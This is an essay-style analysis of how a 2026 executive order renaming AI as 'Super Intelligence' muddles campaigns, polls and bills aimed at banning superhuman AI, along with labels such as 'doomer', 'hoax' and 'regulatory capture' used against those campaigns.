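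Litt (2026) objects to the new name in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, arguing that the shared language already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. The word "artificial" in the old name reminds people that somebody made the thing. In *No, It’s Not “Super Intelligence”*, published in the Catholic magazine Crisis, Sammons (2026) regards most of Trump's renamings as fairly harmless but thinks this one could do wide-ranging damage.

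### One phrase for two bans

"Superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Walker asked the White House whether Trump meant the existing concept and got no immediate answer. There is therefore no good evidence that Trump was targeting the campaigns against superintelligence, though his use of the term still hindered them.

The executive order's term "Super Intelligence" includes everything that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers even a program that recommends films. Campaigners use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, which they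 say nobody has built.

"Ban superintelligence" can therefore describe two very different laws. The campaign means a law that would stop companies from building a particular kind of future machine, but in the government's sense of the word the ban would outlaw spam filters, satellite navigation and every chatbot. The two terms differ only in capital letters and a space, so they sound the same when spoken. An opponent in a radio debate could accuse a campaigner of wanting to ban all AI, and a listener who knew the official usage would have reason to believe it.

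The ambiguity could also embarrass the government. Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage super intelligence". A listener who knows the word from the superintelligence statement will take this as a promise to build the technology its signatories fear. Campaigners could quote him and ask when the public agreed to that.

Polls are more exposed to the confusion than laws are. Suppose that 64% of people support a prohibition on superhuman AI, the figure in the Future of Life Institute's poll, and that 15% would support a ban on all AI, an invented figure. If a quarter of respondents now take "superintelligence" to mean all AI, a pollster who asks about "banning superintelligence" without defining it will find support of

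0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 52%.

Support would appear to have dropped by 12 points even though nobody had changed their mind. To compare answers from before and after September 2026, a pollster has to define the term in the question or use another term, as the institute did with "superhuman AI".

The Sanders–Casar bill is safer because it has its own definitions, whatever their faults, and because its title refers to *artificial* superintelligence. An executive order also cannot rewrite a statute, and Wiley points out that this one changes terminology but not the scope of existing law. But the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until about 28 November, to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. If Congress adopted the new definition, a later ban on superintelligence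 would need to state in its first section that it did not apply to everything the law called "Super Intelligence".

### How far the name had spread by December

The executive branch adopted the term quickly. Kratsios was already using it at the UN Security Council on 23 September. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, announced that it was updating its communications. In *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Carter (2026) reported on 4 October that Trump had set up the force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

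Trump also tried to make the choice of word a test of loyalty by calling people who refused to comply "THE ENEMY", as Thorne (2026) notes in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) describes him as doubling down on the order. If his supporters adopted the term, a speaker's word for the technology would reveal their party allegiance. That would be awkward for campaigns that depend on both Sanders's and Steve Bannon's supporters.

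Outside the government, "AI" remained in use. In November President Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed six weeks after they had signed the White House accord on Super Intelligence. UN Secretary-General Guterres asked that month for an "AI Risk Management Framework". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* attributes the new usage to a small group. On 2 December Tewari was still asking people to stop using the new name, which implies that some had started and that he thought the question was still open.

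MIRI kept "superintelligence" in its "Do Not Accept" advertisements in November, despite the risk of confusion with the government's term. Casar's new slogan, "Ban RSI", avoids that confusion, but the advantage he mentioned was Republican votes. The simplest fix would be to write "artificial superintelligence" in full, as the bill does, or to say "AI smarter than humans". Both are longer than "superintelligence", but the second would be easier to understand even if Trump had never signed his order.

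### "Hoax", "doomer" and "regulatory capture"

Opponents of limits have names for the campaigners as well as for the technology. In his UN speech, Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he called a hoax, and said "the very same people" were behind both. "Doomer", a mocking word for someone who expects catastrophe, similarly presents a forecast as a trait of the person who makes it, so a listener can dismiss the forecast without examining it.

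Such labels might persuade undecided people or only entertain those who already agree. In June, before Trump's speech, 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure that somebody addressed it. If the charge of a hoax has persuaded Trump's own voters, a poll asking the same question now should find a much lower figure among Republicans and about the same figure among Democrats. But Trump also gave the technology its new name to show that it was "the exact opposite" of a hoax, and people who believe him about its power have less reason to think its dangers are imaginary.

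"Regulatory capture", a more serious accusation, means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. The idea is not limited to opponents of regulation, since Lazar and colleagues, who wanted action on present harms, made a similar point about industry leaders in 2023.

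The accusation of regulatory capture lets critics use a campaign's most impressive supporters against it. A letter from more than a thousand employees of AI companies is good evidence that insiders are worried, but someone who suspects capture can cite the same signatures as evidence of a plot. Voters may well be receptive to the accusation. The AI Policy Institute's sample preferred safety standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%, and warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not move the conservatives in the Engagious groups. Neither result measures the effect of the phrase "regulatory capture" itself. A pollster could test that by describing the same licensing law to all respondents and telling half of them that the largest AI companies support it.

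Of the milder names, "pace" is most open to this charge, because company employees wrote the letter and a chief executive wrote the essays. "Pro-human" is least open to it, because none of the six companies that signed the White House accord appears among the organisations on the declaration's website.
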